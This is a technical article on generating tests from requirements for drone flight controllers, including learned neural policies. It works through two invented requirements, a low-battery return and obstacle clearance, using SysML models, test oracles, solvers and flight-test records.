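# Generating tests from requirements for learning-enabled drone flight controllers

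## Requirements, test cases and learned flight controllers

Requirements-based testing checks a system against written statements of what it must do. For each requirement, an engineer devises a situation in which it applies, puts the system in that situation and compares the system's behavior with the requirement. The method developed around handwritten software, where an engineer can usually identify the lines of code that implement a given requirement. Some drones now use neural networks trained to fly by trial and error in simulation, and no part of such a network corresponds to any one requirement.

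A requirement states what a system must do, or must never do, under given conditions. Two invented requirements for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, serve as examples here. The return requirement is that the quadrotor shall enter return mode within 2 seconds when the battery falls below 20 per cent. A mode is one of the autopilot's named ways of flying, such as following a mission or returning to the launch point, so this requirement concerns a switch between a few discrete settings. The clearance requirement is that the quadrotor shall stay at least 1 metre from every obstacle. It concerns a distance that changes continuously and depends on the quadrotor's surroundings.

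### From requirement to verdict

Both examples are plain English sentences, but requirements can take other forms. *Requirements-Based Test Generation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveys 267 papers from 1994 to 2024 and sorts them into five categories by the form of the requirements. Natural-language requirements are free or lightly templated text. Semi-formal requirements add tables, templates or simple diagrams. Model-based requirements describe behaviour as a graph or an automaton, for instance two circles marked "mission" and "return" with an arrow between them. Formal mathematical requirements are formulas. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t, the clearance requirement becomes "d(t) ≥ 1 for every t". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Hybrid requirements mix two or more of these forms.

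Model-based requirements account for 141 of the papers and natural language for 75, although natural language has been the more common choice since 2019. Yang and colleagues classify the Systems Modeling Language (SysML) as semi-formal. Only 22 papers used semi-formal requirements, and only three of those used SysML. One more paper, in the model-based group, used a safety-oriented variant of SysML state machines. Few papers therefore used SysML directly, but 72 per cent of the model-based papers used UML, the software-modelling language from which SysML descends, and many techniques for UML diagrams should carry over.

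Test generation produces test cases, each consisting of inputs, execution conditions and an expected result that together check a requirement. An abstract test case needs concrete values before it can run. In the survey's example, "n is a positive integer" is abstract and "n is 100" is concrete. About 39 per cent of the surveyed papers generated tests directly from the requirements, while the rest first translated the requirements into an intermediate representation. Such a representation is more regular than prose, which makes it easier for a program to process, but the extra translation step can change the meaning.

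A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run was acceptable. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a partial function from sequences of stimuli and observations to true or false. It is "partial" because an oracle may have no answer for some runs. Their stimuli include environmental factors as well as the inputs a tester deliberately supplies, so for a drone they include wind and light. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to check every run, which limits how much testing anyone can automate.

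Barr and colleagues also give two ways of judging an oracle against an imagined "ground truth" that is always right. An oracle is sound if every run it accepts is truly correct, and complete if it accepts every run that is truly correct. Suppose an oracle for the clearance requirement reads the distance ten times a second while the quadrotor flies at up to 10 metres per second. The vehicle can cover a metre between readings, so it can cut inside the limit and out again unnoticed, and the oracle is unsound. Requiring 1.5 metres at every reading makes the oracle sound, because the vehicle is never more than 0.05 seconds, or half a metre of flight, from a reading. But the stricter oracle is incomplete, because it can reject a flight that never came closer than 1.2 metres.

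Traceability is the record of which design elements and tests belong to which requirement. In *Requirements Tracing*, his lecture notes on embedded systems, Peleska (2020) writes that its purpose is to show that nobody has forgotten the requirement and which part of the design is supposed to fulfil it. Engineers often keep the record in a table called a traceability matrix.

### SysML for testers

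SysML is a notation for a system's requirements, structure and behaviour. The Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium, adopted it in 2006. Unlike most modelling languages, it treats each requirement as its own element, drawn as a box of text that other elements can point to. The requirement diagram shows these boxes and the arrows between them. Three kinds of arrow matter most for testing.

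A satisfy arrow runs from a piece of the design to a requirement and means that the piece helps to realise it. For the return requirement, the arrow might start at the transition from mission mode to return mode. Peleska points out that a requirement about behaviour needs a satisfy arrow from at least one behavioural element, so arrows from the battery sensor and the flight computer alone are not enough. A refine arrow comes from a model that makes the requirement's wording more precise. That model is usually not part of the design, and the engineers may build the actual system quite differently. A verify arrow comes from a test case. The SysML 1.6 specification, as quoted by the modelling site Webel, describes it as a dependency between a requirement and a test case, or another element, that can determine whether the system fulfils the requirement. SysML also has a derive relation, for a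 more specific requirement that engineers invent to realise a broader one, and a trace relation, which Peleska says is so loose that test generators ignore it.

OMG's *What is SysML?* summarises other diagrams that describe the expected behaviour itself. A state machine diagram shows the states of a system or part and the events that move it from one to another. The return requirement fits this almost word for word, with a "mission" state, a "return" state and a transition that fires when the charge drops below 20 per cent. An activity diagram shows the flow of data and control between activities, such as reading the battery voltage, estimating the charge and commanding the mode. A parametric diagram holds constraints on quantities, so the clearance requirement belongs there as an inequality over the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle.

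Peleska works through one full example, on a car's turn indicator with no learned part. The requirement is, roughly, that moving the lever to the left while the ignition is on starts the left-hand lights flashing. Satisfy arrows link it to three transitions in the state machine: one starts from no flashing, one overrides the emergency lights and one changes over from the right-hand side. The method depends mainly on these arrows, because they tell the tester which parts of the behaviour to exercise. Here they give three test cases, one per transition. For the start from no flashing, Peleska reads the necessary conditions off the arrows (emergency switch off, ignition on, lever in neutral and then left) and follows the wiring in the model outwards to find which physical connectors a tester can reach. The wiring also shows a condition missing from the requirement, that the lamps stay dark unless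 the battery voltage is between 10 and 15 volts. A test at 9 volts would therefore fail a correct controller. The finished script sets 12.0 volts, moves the lever and checks the lamp currents within 5 milliseconds.

OMG approved SysML version 2 in July 2025 after seven years of work, according to *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025). Models now have a textual notation beside the graphical one, and a standard programming interface lets other software navigate, query and update them. A test generator can therefore, in principle, fetch requirements and state machines from any conforming tool without a special adapter for each vendor. The language is built on a new formal core, the Kernel Modeling Language, instead of UML. Version 2 also has verification cases. According to the tutorial *Module 9*, each case names its subject (the element under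 test), states as its objective which requirement it verifies, and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Version 1 already had test cases with verdicts, so the practical gain for testers probably lies in the textual notation and the programming interface.

### What a learned flight controller is

A conventional drone divides flight control among layers. *Controller Diagrams*, in the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, shows the layers for multicopters as a cascade in which each passes a target to the next. The position controller compares the vehicle's position with its target and commands a velocity. The velocity controller turns the velocity error into an acceleration, which the software converts into a total thrust and a tilt. The attitude controller turns the error in tilt and heading into a rotation rate, and the rate controller computes the correction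 that the motors must produce. The outer part of such a cascade, which determines where and how fast to fly, is the navigation controller. The inner part, which holds or changes roll, pitch and yaw, is the attitude controller.

Engineers can replace any of these layers with a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the vehicle senses to a control command. *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned policy only for the outer loop and keeps the classical inner loop. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) replaces both loops with a single network that maps the vehicle's motion to four motor commands.

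Their training shows how reinforcement learning works. At each step the simulated quadrotor is in some state: its position, orientation, linear and angular velocity, motor speeds and previous command, plus a random force that stands in for wind. The policy chooses an action, the four motor commands. The simulator computes the next state and a reward, a number that says how good the step was:

r = 1.5 − ‖p‖ − 0.2 · arccos(1 − |q_z|) − ‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖ − 100 · [flight terminated]

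Here p is the position relative to the target, q_z is an orientation component that is zero when the heading is correct, and a_t is the current action. The bracket equals 1 if the step ended the flight and 0 otherwise. A quadrotor that hovers exactly on target with steady motors receives a reward of 1.5 per step. If it strays more than 20 arm lengths from the target, exceeds 2 metres per second or spins faster than 35 radians per second, it loses 100 and the flight ends. An episode is one flight, from a starting state to termination or a time limit. Most episodes start with the vehicle displaced, moving and tilted by up to 90 degrees.

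The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards, discounting each further step by a factor of 0.99. At 100 steps per second, a reward one second away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The reward is not a requirement, and this one has no terms for obstacles, the battery or deadlines.

Eschmann and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 "teacher" policies, each specialised for a simulated quadrotor with its own mass, size, thrust curve and motor delay. Each training run took a million steps, or 31 minutes on one laptop core. The policy that actually flies is a single, much smaller network with 2,084 parameters. It was trained only to imitate the teachers, by reducing the squared difference between its motor commands and theirs. The network receives no input identifying the quadrotor it is flying, but it has a small memory and can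 infer what it needs from how the vehicle responds. A linear model fitted to the contents of that memory predicted the vehicle's thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.949.

They then flew the same network, with no retraining, on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a figure-eight that takes 5.5 seconds per loop, the root-mean-square tracking error ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 metres. On the Crazyflie, a 35-gram research drone, the error was 0.19 metres, against 0.17 for a policy trained for that drone alone. The network also held a larger quadrotor steady outdoors in wind of about 7 metres per second with stronger gusts, kept a vehicle hovering while it carried 1.2 kilograms of water bottles, and righted another after a blow from below tipped it past 90 degrees. Some vehicles bobbed slowly up and down. The researchers attribute this to delayed velocity measurements,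 and they could reproduce it in simulation with delays of 10 to 30 milliseconds. Training covered thrust-to-weight ratios only up to 5, and a simulated quadrotor with a ratio of about 12 stayed stable but missed its altitude by a substantial margin.

This is impressive flying, and the network is now available outside the laboratory as an experimental module of PX4 version 1.18, according to PX4's *RAPTOR* page. PX4 advises new users to switch it on for only a split second at first, with a spring-loaded switch that falls back to a conventional mode. To judge the controller from its tracking error, an engineer still has to decide how much error is too much for a given purpose. A root-mean-square error of 0.29 metres means that the vehicle strayed at least that far at some moment, so a planner that leaves 1.2 metres between the path and a wall could not count on meeting the clearance requirement.

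The learned component's place in the system also matters. The network receives no information about obstacles, so if a quadrotor under its control hits a pillar, the fault may lie with the component that supplied the target positions. A test of the clearance requirement has to include that component. The return requirement barely involves the network, because other software decides when to change modes.

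### Test cases for the two requirements

The table gives one abstract and one concrete test case for each requirement. All the values are invented.

| | Return requirement | Clearance requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract test case | The vehicle is flying a mission with a valid position estimate. The battery charge falls below the threshold. Expected: return mode within the time limit. | The vehicle flies towards a goal, with an obstacle close to the direct line. Expected: the distance never falls below the limit. |
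| Concrete test case: conditions | Altitude 30 m, mission mode, position estimate valid, no wind | Hover 2 m above the ground; wind 3 m/s from the left; a pillar of radius 0.3 m stands 10 m ahead and 0.4 m right of the line |
| Concrete test case: inputs | Charge reads 21 per cent until t = 10 s, then 19 per cent | Goal 20 m straight ahead, speed limit 4 m/s |
| Concrete test case: expected result | Mode reads "return" no later than t = 12 s | At least 1 m between hull and pillar at every simulation step for 15 s |

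Neither requirement is quite complete. On ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the low-battery response can be a return to the launch point, but ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* page lists exceptions: the software does nothing if the motors are already disarmed or the vehicle is already returning or landing, it disarms the motors if the vehicle has landed, and it cannot return without a good position estimate. According to PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, when several failsafes trigger at once, PX4 takes the more severe action, so landing can override returning. The return requirement doesn't account for any of these cases, and a tester who followed its wording would fail an autopilot for sensibly staying on the ground. The clearance requirement, read literally, forbids landing if the ground counts as an obstacle.

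For the return requirement, though, a tester can list the gaps. If an autopilot has eight modes, the vehicle is either airborne or landed, and the position estimate is either good or bad, there are 32 combinations. Testing each with a few charge readings on either side of 20 per cent takes perhaps a hundred runs. Altitude and wind can mostly stay fixed because the model of the mode logic does not include them.

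Testers have no such reason to leave variables out when they test the clearance requirement. Whether the quadrotor keeps its distance depends on the closed loop, in which controller and vehicle act on each other over time, and almost any physical quantity can change the result. Suppose a tester uses one stationary pillar and varies only eight quantities: the pillar's two coordinates and its radius, the flight speed, the wind's speed and direction, the payload and the sensor delay. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take 100 million runs, or nearly 48 years of flight at 15 seconds per run.

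A behavioural model would normally limit the number of test cases. Peleska needed three for the turn indicator because three transitions implemented the required behaviour, and it was defensible to stop after covering each once. A learned navigation controller has no transitions. The only accurate satisfy arrow runs from the whole network to the requirement, so the tester has no list of parts to cover and no obvious point at which to stop.

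## Computing test inputs from SysML behaviour models

If a behavioural model exists, software can do most of the work that Peleska did by hand for the turn indicator. With the tools described here, engineers only model the expected behaviour, and a program computes the test inputs, their timing and the expected results, so engineers don't have to write executable SysML test cases themselves, as they sometimes do. The main example is RT-Tester, which Verified Systems International developed with Peleska's group at the University of Bremen. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (Peleska, 2013) describes its newer model-based functions, which were added to a tool that had by then been in industrial use for about 15 years. Neither these tools nor the systems they tested contained a learned part.

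### From state machine to symbolic test case

The engineer starts with a model of the system under test, in which state machines turn inputs into outputs. The model can also include a part that describes the environment and restricts the inputs. Without this part, the generator may produce any input sequence within each signal's range, including sequences that could never occur.

For the return requirement, the first part can be a machine with two states, MISSION and RETURN, and one transition between them with the condition "charge < 20". Suppose that the charge reading is a whole percentage and that the environment model lets it fall by at most one point between readings. In the state machine, the transition fires as soon as its condition is true. The oracle applies the 2-second limit later, as a tolerance.

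The engineer then draws a satisfy arrow from the transition to the requirement. In RT-Tester this arrow has an exact meaning: every path through the model that at some point covers the linked element is a witness for the requirement, and therefore a candidate test. That is enough for the tool to write a symbolic test case, a formula that describes all suitable paths without fixing their values. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of states, the formula is

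F (MISSION ∧ charge < 20)

where F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". RETURN does not appear in it. The generator considers only paths that the model allows, and on those paths the change to RETURN follows automatically.

In the automotive projects that Peleska evaluated with Daimler, roughly 80 per cent of the requirements were about this simple, as testing them only required covering one of a set of individual model elements. For the rest, an engineer had to write a more complex LTL formula and link it to the requirement.

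### Solving for inputs and times

To find concrete values, RT-Tester joins the test case and the model in one formula:

J(s₀) ∧ Φ(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Φ(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ G(sₙ)

Each s is a complete state of the model, here the mode, the charge and the time. J describes the starting state. Φ is the transition relation, which is true of two states exactly when the model can go from the first to the second in a single step. G is the goal, here that the mode is MISSION and the charge is below 20. The tool passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values making a formula of logic and arithmetic true or shows that none exist.

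Suppose the quadrotor starts in MISSION with a charge of 22 per cent. With n = 1, the charge can reach only 21, so there is no solution. With n = 2, it can reach 20, which is still not below 20. With n = 3, the solver finds the readings 22, 21, 20 and 19, together with a time for each.

The solver's running time generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Automated Test Case Generation with SMT-Solving and Abstract Interpretation* (Peleska, Vorobev and Lapschies, 2011) therefore adds a faster calculation before the solver runs, which tracks ranges instead of single values. In the example, the possible charge is 21–22 after one step, 20–22 after two and 19–22 after three. Only the third range contains a value below 20, so the solver can skip the first two attempts. On five Daimler models, of functions such as power windows and automatic engine stop, this made generation 1.44 times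 faster on average, and 3.09 times faster when the generator could also go back to earlier states and search again from there. However, generation became slower for one engine-stop configuration, and in one turn-indicator configuration the generator reached only 8 of 46 goals within its limit of 35 steps, whichever technique it used.

A valid solution can also be a poor test. *Property-oriented Model-Based Testing With Fuzzing* (Huang, Krafczyk and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simplified turn indicator that, like Peleska's, goes dark when the battery voltage is out of range. One valid input sequence turned on the left lamp and dropped the voltage a millisecond later, too soon for test equipment to confirm that the lamp had been lit. Another switched off the ignition just as the voltage dropped, so the test could not show which event had darkened the lamps. The paper's generator therefore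 adds two conditions to the formula. The states before and after the transition must each last long enough to observe, 100 milliseconds in the example, and inputs that could interfere must stay constant. A test of the return requirement needs the same care, because if the radio link fails just as the battery runs low, the quadrotor may return because of the lost link rather than the low battery.

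Huang and colleagues also computed test inputs without the solver. They translated the model into an executable program and used a fuzzer, which runs a program repeatedly with randomly altered inputs, until a run satisfied the LTL formula. The fuzzer succeeded in all 20 attempts at each of five symbolic test cases. Average times ranged from 3 to 128 seconds, and the slowest attempt took 394 seconds. For a model of this size, then, test inputs can be found by running the model, without encoding it as a formula for a solver.

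### The oracle and the values around the limits

Finally, RT-Tester turns the solution into a test procedure that sends each input to the system at the computed time. It also generates an oracle from the same state machines. During the test, the oracle receives the same inputs as the system and compares the system's outputs with its own. The comparison is continuous because checks at selected moments can miss an output that is wrong only briefly, as *A Real-World Benchmark Model for Testing Concurrent Real-Time Systems* (Peleska, Honisch and colleagues, 2011) points out.

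Each output has three tolerances: how far it may deviate from the expected value, how late it may change, and how early. For the return requirement, the mode must match exactly and may change up to 2 seconds late but not early.

Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of ranges, for instance by writing "≤" instead of "<". Boundary value analysis therefore tests just below, on and just above each limit. For the battery, the test readings are 19, 20 and 21 per cent. The 2-second limit applies to an output, which the tester cannot set, so the oracle has to check whether each run meets it. The table shows the verdicts for some invented runs.

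| Charge readings | Observed mode | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 21 until t = 10 s, then 20 | MISSION throughout | Pass |
| 21 until t = 10 s, then 20 | RETURN from t = 11 s | Fail: the charge never fell below 20 |
| 20 until t = 10 s, then 19 | RETURN from t = 11.9 s | Pass |
| 20 until t = 10 s, then 19 | RETURN from t = 12.0 s | Pass |
| 20 until t = 10 s, then 19 | RETURN from t = 12.1 s | Fail: too late |
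| 20 until t = 10 s, 19 until t = 11.5 s, then 20 | MISSION throughout | Fail: the model changed to RETURN at t = 10 s |

The last verdict is debatable because the English requirement doesn't specify whether the quadrotor must still return home after a dip that ends before the deadline. The engineer who drew the state machine made a single low reading enough, perhaps without noticing that this was a choice. If it was a mistake, the generated oracle contains it too. The oracle also lacks anything the engineer left out, such as the exception for a quadrotor that has already landed.

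### State, transition and condition coverage

Coverage criteria determine when the test generator can stop. Peleska and colleagues list three common criteria, including state coverage, which requires the tests to visit every state of the model, and transition coverage, which requires them to take every transition. In the two-state machine, one flight with a low battery achieves both. The two criteria differ once the pilot can also order a return, because this adds a second transition between the same two states. A flight in which the pilot orders a return then visits both states without taking the low-battery transition.

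Condition coverage concerns the parts of a transition's condition. Suppose the battery transition requires "charge < 20 and position estimate valid". The usual criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each part changes the outcome on its own:

| Charge < 20 | Position estimate valid | Expected mode |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | RETURN |
| False | True | MISSION |
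| True | False | MISSION |

Transition coverage requires only the test in the first row. A program that ignored the position estimate would pass that test but fail the one in the third row. Aviation guidance specifies MC/DC of the code for the most critical software. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (Sun, Brain and colleagues, 2017) adds boundary values to MC/DC, which raises the number of testing conditions from three to eight for an example requirement with two numerical limits.

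### The turn indicator of a production car

The largest public demonstration of RT-Tester uses a model that Daimler built to test the turn indicators of Mercedes cars. The model covers ordinary signalling and the flashing that follows an emergency, a crash, a theft alarm or the locking of the doors. Daimler drew it in UML 2, whose state machines work in much the same way as SysML's.

One of its tests shows that the solver can fill in steps the engineer leaves out. The engineer asked for a path on which the theft alarm is armed but silent for two seconds and then goes off. The request did not mention that the alarm is armed only when the doors are locked. The solver still produced a sequence that starts by locking the doors with the remote control, because the model allows no other way to reach the goal.

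Universität Bremen's *Test Generation Benchmarks* reports how long a tool took to generate tests covering the whole model. Three tests covered every basic state and took 207 seconds to generate. Covering every transition took 11 tests and 229 seconds, including 147 seconds for a single test of turn signalling during emergency flashing. Three more tests, generated in 25 seconds, completed MC/DC coverage. Generation times varied more for tests that engineers specified themselves. Three took between 3 and 9 seconds each, and one about crash flashing took 976 seconds.

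These are good results for a production model with many interacting state machines, but they measure how quickly the tool can reach each part of the model, not how many faults the tests would find in a controller. A benchmark for fault finding was still marked as under construction when the university last updated the page in 2022. *Model-Based Testing* (Brauer and Peleska, 2015) gives figures from the company that sells the tool, which put the effort at 30 per cent less than conventional testing on a new project, including building the model, and up to 90 per cent less when a long-lived product is tested repeatedly.

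### Starting from sentences or from a verified model

An error in the model ends up in the tests, so it makes sense to check the model first. ASSERT, a set of tools from General Electric (GE), does this for requirements written in structured English. In *Flight Critical Software and Systems Development Using ASSERT™*, Siu, Moitra and colleagues begin with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a domain, such as a drone, its battery and its failure states, and the relations between them. Engineers then use these terms to write sentences in a fixed form. The return requirement might read "SYSTEM shall set mode of Autopilot to Return when charge of Battery < 20".

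Before anyone writes code, a theorem prover checks the requirements for conflicts and gaps, among other things. If another requirement set the mode to Land whenever the position estimate is invalid, the prover could report a conflict and give a charge of 15 per cent with no valid estimate as an example. If no requirement set the mode at 20 per cent or above, the completeness check would fail. RT-Tester's oracle would reproduce whatever the engineer had drawn for these cases.

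Siu and colleagues applied ASSERT to the contingency manager of a drone that inspects flare stacks for the oil and gas industry. The contingency manager is conventional C++ software that decides how the drone should respond to faults. The first analysis found two requirements that set the drone's failure state to different values in the same situation, because one of them was missing a condition. After the correction, ASSERT generated 105 test cases, again using solvers and criteria such as MC/DC and boundary values. In the published example, the code correctly rejected a battery warning threshold of 101 and accepted one of 100. The example only calls one function with two pairs of numbers, so its only connection to the drone is through the requirements. Siu and colleagues do not report how many faults the 105 tests found in the code.

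TTool, a free SysML tool, can both prove properties of a model and generate tests from it. *Direct Model-checking of SysML Models* describes how TTool applies model checking, an automatic exploration of the states a model can reach, to SysML block and state machine diagrams. *Test Sequence Generation From Formally Verified SysML Models*, by de Saqui-Sannes and Apvrille, builds on this to generate tests. Its two case studies concern conformance (whether an implementation behaves like its model) and interoperability (whether separate implementations work together). For the return requirement, an engineer could first prove that the model never remains in MISSION with a charge below 20, and then derive test sequences from it. Such a proof can rule out a model that breaks a stated property, but it cannot reveal missing properties.

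### The clearance requirement and a neural policy

RT-Tester, ASSERT and TTool all rely on a model that specifies the right response to every input. Engineers can write such a model for a change of flight mode, but usually not for a neural policy that steers around obstacles.

Suppose such a policy chooses the heading of a quadrotor 0.4 metres wide, and a pillar of radius 0.3 metres stands 10 metres straight ahead. To keep 1 metre between hull and pillar, the centre of the quadrotor must pass at least 1.5 metres from the centre of the pillar. On a straight course, any heading about 9 degrees or more to either side keeps this distance. An oracle of RT-Tester's usual form needs one expected heading and a tolerance. If the expected heading is 10 degrees to the left and the tolerance is 1 degree, the oracle rejects a policy that steers safely to the right. Widening the tolerance to 20 degrees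 makes headings on both sides acceptable, but the oracle then also accepts a heading straight into the pillar.

Peleska proposes a different oracle for large systems whose behaviour nobody can model completely. It checks whether a run obeys certain constraints instead of comparing the run with one expected sequence of outputs. This suits the clearance requirement well, because the policy may then pass the pillar on either side.

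Such a constraint gives the generator very little from which to compute tests, however. As a state machine, it has no transitions and a single state, FLYING, in which the distance must be at least 1 metre. One flight across an empty field therefore achieves full state coverage. The solver also cannot choose the distance as it chose the battery charge, because the distance is a result of the closed loop. ASSERT's sentences have the same difficulty, because they prescribe values for the software to set, and the software sets a heading or a speed, not the distance to a pillar.

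An engineer could, in principle, put the network and the quadrotor's physics into the transition relation Φ and have the solver look for a pillar position and a wind that bring the vehicle too close to the pillar. But this model would describe what the policy does rather than what it should do, so an oracle generated from it would pass the policy even if the vehicle hit the pillar. The verdict would have to come from the 1-metre limit, which the engineer wrote separately, and the solver would search for a flight that breaks this limit instead of trying to cover the model.

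## Running SysML test cases on simulated systems and in flight tests

The clearance requirement has to be tested on a real or simulated quadrotor, because the distance to a pillar depends on how the quadrotor flies. SysML can hold equations, but engineers usually build a full simulation in another program, such as Simulink, a block-diagram tool for modelling dynamic systems. They then have to connect that simulation to the requirements and test cases in the SysML model. Marley and Ji (2026), in *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models*, make this connection with test cases that run inside the SysML tool.

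They reviewed ten earlier attempts and found two weaknesses. Six of the ten relied on one vendor's product, MagicDraw, and most of those that used SysML depended on parametric diagrams. Such diagrams suit a numerical target, such as a minimum flight time, but they cannot express an order of events or a response to a timeout, both of which the return requirement involves.

### From a sentence to an executable test case

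Marley and Ji start from requirements written in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, a set of sentence patterns that Mavin and colleagues published in 2009. WHEN introduces an event, WHILE a state, IF … THEN an unwanted event and WHERE an optional feature. A requirement that always applies has no keyword, and a complex requirement can combine several. In EARS, the return requirement might read:

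WHILE the quadrotor is in mission mode, WHEN the battery charge falls below 20 per cent, the autopilot shall enter return mode within 2 seconds.

The original sentence did not mention mission mode. Adding it accounts for some exceptions on ArduPilot's list, such as a vehicle already landing, but not for the missing position estimate.

Marley and Ji then map each part of an EARS sentence to SysML elements. Applied to the return requirement, their mapping looks roughly like this:

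| Part of the sentence | Return requirement | Element in the SysML test |
|---|---|---|
| System name | the autopilot | The block under test, with its ports |
| State | in mission mode | A condition on the mode |
| Trigger | charge falls below 20 per cent | A new value on the port that carries the charge |
| Response | enter return mode | An action that waits for the mode to change |
| Time limit | within 2 seconds | A time event |

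EARS has no separate field for the time limit, which is written as part of the response. Marley and Ji suggest that adding a field for constraints would make the patterns more precise for testing.

The test case itself is an activity diagram, which the SysML tool can execute. Sequence diagrams, which show messages passing between parts, would cover more of the EARS patterns, but fewer tools can run them. A test of the return requirement could have these steps:

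1. Set the charge to 21 per cent and wait until the mode reads "mission". If this takes more than 30 seconds, end with the verdict "error".
2. Set the charge to 19 per cent and start a 2-second timer.
3. Wait for the mode to change or the timer to run out, whichever happens first.
4. If the mode changed first, compare it with "return" and give the verdict "pass" if they match and "fail" if they don't. If the timer ran out first, the verdict is "fail".

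An engineer chooses the values 21 and 19 here, whereas RT-Tester would compute them with a solver. The "error" verdict is useful because a simulated quadrotor that never started its mission has not broken the requirement. Marley and Ji's template for new test cases includes such a timeout.

The clearance requirement is harder to test this way because it always applies, so it has no trigger and no specific moment for the check. Marley and Ji tested one such requirement, an upper limit on an output signal, by waiting a set time and then reading the signal. That is reasonable for a signal that rises to its limit and stays there. But a quadrotor can pass too close to a pillar and be well clear of it a second later, so the test case would have to check the distance throughout the flight.

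### Importing the simulation

To run the test, the SysML tool has to exchange values with the simulation. Marley and Ji use the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), an open standard for packaging a simulation so that other programs can run it. The packaged simulation appears in the SysML model as a block with input and output ports. The test case sets the inputs and monitors the outputs, and the tool stores the verdict in the model when the test ends. Because a verify arrow links the test case to its requirement, an engineer can find the latest result from the requirement.

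The system under test was a toy example with no learned part. It multiplied a signal by five and capped the result at 25, so an input of 3 gave 15 and an input of 6 gave 25. It also contained a small state machine for testing responses to messages. The published log covers eleven runs in July and August 2025. Some of the early runs ended in "inconclusive", "error" or "fail", and the last five runs passed all five test cases.

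Marley and Ji judged their process against 19 needs, such as linking test cases to requirements and setting the order of tests. It met 18 in one SysML tool, Magic Systems of Systems Architect, and 17 in another, IBM Rhapsody. Only three practitioners supplied the needs, and Marley and Ji say a complete list would require a larger group.

The process did not generate test cases directly from requirements in either tool. An engineer can use the EARS mapping as a guide but still has to copy the template and draw the test. Rhapsody also could not save results in the model during a run, a feature the practitioners had rated as essential. It could not compile test cases that contained timeouts or waited for a value to change, so Marley and Ji had to move the timeouts into a separate state machine. An engineer who drew the return test in one tool would therefore have to redraw part of it for the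 other.

SysML version 2 may not solve this problem. Its textual notation and programming interface should make test cases easier to transfer, but the language has no standard for executing models. Marley and Ji expect differences between tools to persist.

The exported simulation does not produce exactly the same numbers as the original. If the two can differ by 5 centimetres, a flight that passes a pillar at 1.02 metres in the exported simulation might violate the clearance requirement in the original. Also, if the tools exchange values every 0.1 seconds, the test case may detect a mode change up to 0.1 seconds late and fail an autopilot that met the deadline.

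An imported block could in principle contain a neural policy along with the quadrotor's physics, because the test case uses only the block's inputs and outputs. Marley and Ji did not try this, and with a toy system they could not show how many faults such tests would find in a real controller.

### Testing a robot's own software

*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) connects SysML to the software that runs on a ground robot. The robot's programs communicate through ROS 2, a widely used set of libraries and tools for robot software. An engineer describes a component in SysML, such as a laser scanner with its range and resolution, and links it to the corresponding software. A tool called PERFECT then generates the configuration, runs simulations on several computers and returns the measurements to the SysML model.

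A second tool, VERITAS, checks systems in three ways. It translates SysML state machines and activity diagrams into a form that the model checker UPPAAL can analyse. For parts too complex for model checking, it estimates failure rates from many simulations. It also generates monitors that raise an alarm when the robot violates a requirement during operation. On a drone, model checking would suit the return requirement because the mode logic has few states. The clearance requirement would mostly depend on simulations and monitors.

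The case studies demonstrate different parts of this system. In one, the researchers chose the robot's sensors from 8,192 possible combinations. Calculations reduced these to 92, and the researchers simulated only seven. This saves much computing time, but the simulations can't reveal whether the calculations wrongly excluded a good combination. In another, the researchers compared two path planners at four noise levels and three levels of risk aversion, over 50 runs. The planner designed to avoid rare bad outcomes failed much less often than the standard one and had shorter worst-case paths, but needed somewhat more computation.

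In the case study closest to requirements-based testing, three robots each had to reach a goal while avoiding certain areas. Baras and colleagues linked these requirements to the robots with satisfy arrows and translated them into signal temporal logic. An optimiser then planned paths that met the formulas. After the robots had driven, VERITAS calculated a robustness value for each run, which is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if it didn't. The values were 0.199, −0.04 and 0.999, so the second robot narrowly violated its requirement even though its planned path met it. Checking only the plan would have missed this violation. VERITAS wrote each value back into the SysML model beside the corresponding robot.

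That planner had no learned part, but the robot's object detector did. Such a detector can misplace an object slightly without warning, so Baras and colleagues enlarged the box around each detected object. They used conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the detector's errors on labelled examples. With the error rate set at 10 per cent, the enlarged box contains the object with a probability of at least 90 per cent, provided the examples represent the conditions the robot will meet. In the published example, the robot kept clear of objects whose extent the original detector had underestimated. However, Baras and colleagues give no collision rates, and the distance a robot keeps also depends on its planner and controller.

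### Planning and recording flight tests

Engineers have so far used SysML in flight testing mainly to plan tests and record their results. *Advancing DOD Test & Evaluation Through a System Profile* (Colombi, Jacques and Stern, 2025) describes a small set of SysML extensions for this purpose. Colombi, Jacques and Stern considered the existing UML Testing Profile, a standard vocabulary for test models with 126 elements and 79 relationships, too large for a simple test programme. In their version, a test card describes a test and links to requirements through verify relationships, and each test point records one run of that test, including the drone's configuration and the result.

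They applied the extensions to a six-rotor drone that students at the US Air Force Institute of Technology had built to inspect buildings. They describe no learned component in the drone. The example had 17 test points, some from flights and some from calculations in the model. The flights combined altitudes of 8 and 10 metres with speeds of 1 and 2 metres per second. One requirement was that the drone stay airborne for at least 15 minutes.

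Of the first three test points for the inspection flight, the first was inconclusive because the team had set a cautious minimum battery voltage for ending the flight, the second failed after 14 minutes, and the third passed. The first result shows how two requirements can interact. A higher threshold for the return requirement would bring a drone home earlier, which could make it fail an endurance requirement.

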